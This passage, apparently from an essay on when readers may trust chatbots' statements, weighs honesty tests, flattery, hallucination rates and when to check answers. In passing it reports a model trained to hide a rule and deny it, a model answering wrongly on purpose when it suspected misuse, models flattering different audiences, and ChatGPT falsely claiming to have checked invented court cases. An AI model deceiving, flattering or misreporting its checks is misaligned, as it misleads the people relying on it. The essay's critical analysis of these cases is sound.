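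Ren and colleagues also improved honesty somewhat by intervening on models' internal states. Together with the later score, this suggests that honesty under pressure depends a good deal on what developers train for. Developers can also train a model to be dishonest, and the test cases Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog include a model trained to follow a hidden rule and deny doing so. In another case, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an ordinary commercial model, gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user meant to misuse the answers.

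Flattery falls between error and insincerity. Ren and colleagues mention evaluations by Perez and others in which models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences. If a model tells a sceptic one thing and an enthusiast another, at least one of the answers does not reflect any settled view. A reader can test for this by asking the question again in a new conversation, without revealing which answer he hopes for.

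### Does knowing that it is a machine defeat the default?

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is a machine, and the question is whether that knowledge is a defeater.

There is a simple argument against presuming that a language model's statements are true. People came to understand and accept speech in normal conditions, where the speakers were human and there were no language models. So a reader who knows that a text comes from a language model knows that those conditions no longer hold.

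This doesn't follow, because people often use their abilities outside the conditions that formed them. Human eyesight didn't evolve for looking out of aeroplanes, but a passenger who sees a lake below her is still entitled to believe that it is there. Novelty defeats a warrant only if the person has reason to think that it affects reliability. Magnus gives an example in which the warrant survives. When a shop's website lists an item as out of stock, he believes it, although he knows that no person told him so.

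Other readers know that pretraining rewards plausible text, that many tests reward guessing, and that ratings can reward agreement. They may also have seen a chatbot make things up. This gives them reason to think that a chatbot's answer would read just as well if it were false, though it gives them no reason to think that Spokane is wetter than Seattle. They are like the person who learned that the lighting was strange and so could no longer rely on the wall's looking red.

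The stranger from Spokane does not lose the presumption in this way, because the hearer only lacks information about her, whereas a chatbot's reader has information that counts against moving from "this makes sense" to "this is true". This argument extends Burge's account, which was not written with chatbots in mind. A defender could resist it by pointing to how accurate chatbots are on everyday subjects, but a reader who relies on that track record no longer needs the presumption.

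The answer may eventually be different for children who learn to speak partly from machines, as some now will, because machines will be part of their normal conditions. If their trust in those machines reliably gave them true beliefs, Burge's account might extend the entitlement to them. If it did not, their trust would have been unreliable in the conditions that formed it, and they might lack an entitlement that their grandparents had. The intelligibility of the machines' sentences would not settle which of these had happened.

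People can keep trusting a system's statements even when they are no longer entitled to presume them true. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues note that chatbots say "I" and that some display their answers word by word, as if someone were writing them. They argue that people tend to trust a chatbot more the more it resembles a person. They want readers to match their trust to how trustworthy the system is, which is hard when nobody outside the company knows what went into it. In March 2023, one of them asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, and it wrongly answered 1802.

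In his master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He claims that neither reductionism, anti-reductionism nor a mixture of the two justifies immediate trust in a language model as an ordinary testifier, but that a model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances. These claims are consistent, even though we usually expect more of experts, if an expert's credibility has to come from evidence about performance in a subject, which is the kind of evidence that exists for models.

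### When to believe, when to look up the record and when to check

A reader can accept what a chatbot says by default, accept it only in subjects where tests have shown it to be accurate, or check each claim. The reasonable choice depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and how easily the reader could find it.

Accepting an answer without further thought is reasonable when many people have written about the fact and little depends on it. Someone curious about the capital of Washington State can simply believe the answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely hallucinate about capitals, because the training text repeats them so often. It is also reasonable when a mistake would quickly become obvious, as with a suggestion about which menu contains a computer's printer settings. In both cases the reader relies on what he knows about the subject, not on the presumption.

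For less familiar facts, a reader needs a measured record of how often a model is right when it answers, because a score that counts silence as failure can favour a model that guesses. How accurate the model must be depends on the stakes, by the same rule that applies to guessing in exams. If a false belief would harm him three times as much as a true one would help him, he should act on an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. On SimpleQA's questions, none of the four models in the table met that standard with a single answer. With the remedy, Gemini 3 Pro met it and GPT-5 was almost exactly at the threshold. If a false belief would do nine times as much harm as a true one would do good, he would need 90%, which none of the models reached.

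Magnus doubts that such figures are much use, because error rates differ between chatbots, subjects and wordings, and companies keep changing their systems. He gives the example of a thesis in the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers mention by name. ChatGPT answered questions about the well-known argument behind it quite well but got the thesis wrong. A reader who had tested the chatbot on what he already knew would have wrongly trusted its account of the thesis. The example is a good reason to expect errors when moving from a common topic to a rare one, but it doesn't show that a recent test of the same system, on questions like the reader's own, is useless.

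Checking every claim is the safest policy, but it often wastes time. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time in some subject, and a check takes two minutes and always finds the error. If an undetected error would waste an hour, a reader who doesn't check a claim loses 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, so he should check. If an error would waste twenty minutes, he loses only 1 minute on average, so skipping the check saves time. An error in a dose of medicine or a legal filing would do so much harm that he should check even if the system is very accurate.

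Questioning a chatbot again is only a limited check on what it has said. Magnus recalls two lawyers who in 2023 submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Magnus infers that asking one chatbot several times leaves a reader little better off than asking it once. The SimpleQA results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least when the answers are independent. A second answer exposed many of the errors, so disagreement between answers is a good reason to doubt them. But agreement is only a modest reason to believe them, since between 13% and 37% of the answers that passed this check were still wrong because a model can make the same mistake twice.

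Sometimes the reader can make a better check, by opening a page the chatbot found on the web and judging that source instead, or by running a program it wrote. Magnus asks why anyone who consults traditional sources should consult a chatbot at all. One answer is that finding something is often much harder than checking it. A lawyer may spend an afternoon looking for a relevant case, but she needs only a few minutes to find out whether a case the chatbot cited exists.

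Whether a chatbot's statements may be presumed true also depends on who wrote its instructions. The honesty tests show that a model can have the right information and still say something else because its instructions encourage it to. A person who asks a general-purpose chatbot a neutral question has less reason to worry about this than a customer on a company's website, who cannot see what the company has told the chatbot to say. If a dealer's chatbot assures a buyer that a car's gearbox is sound, the buyer has good reason to have a mechanic check it, because the dealer gains from the sale and no published accuracy score covers that car.
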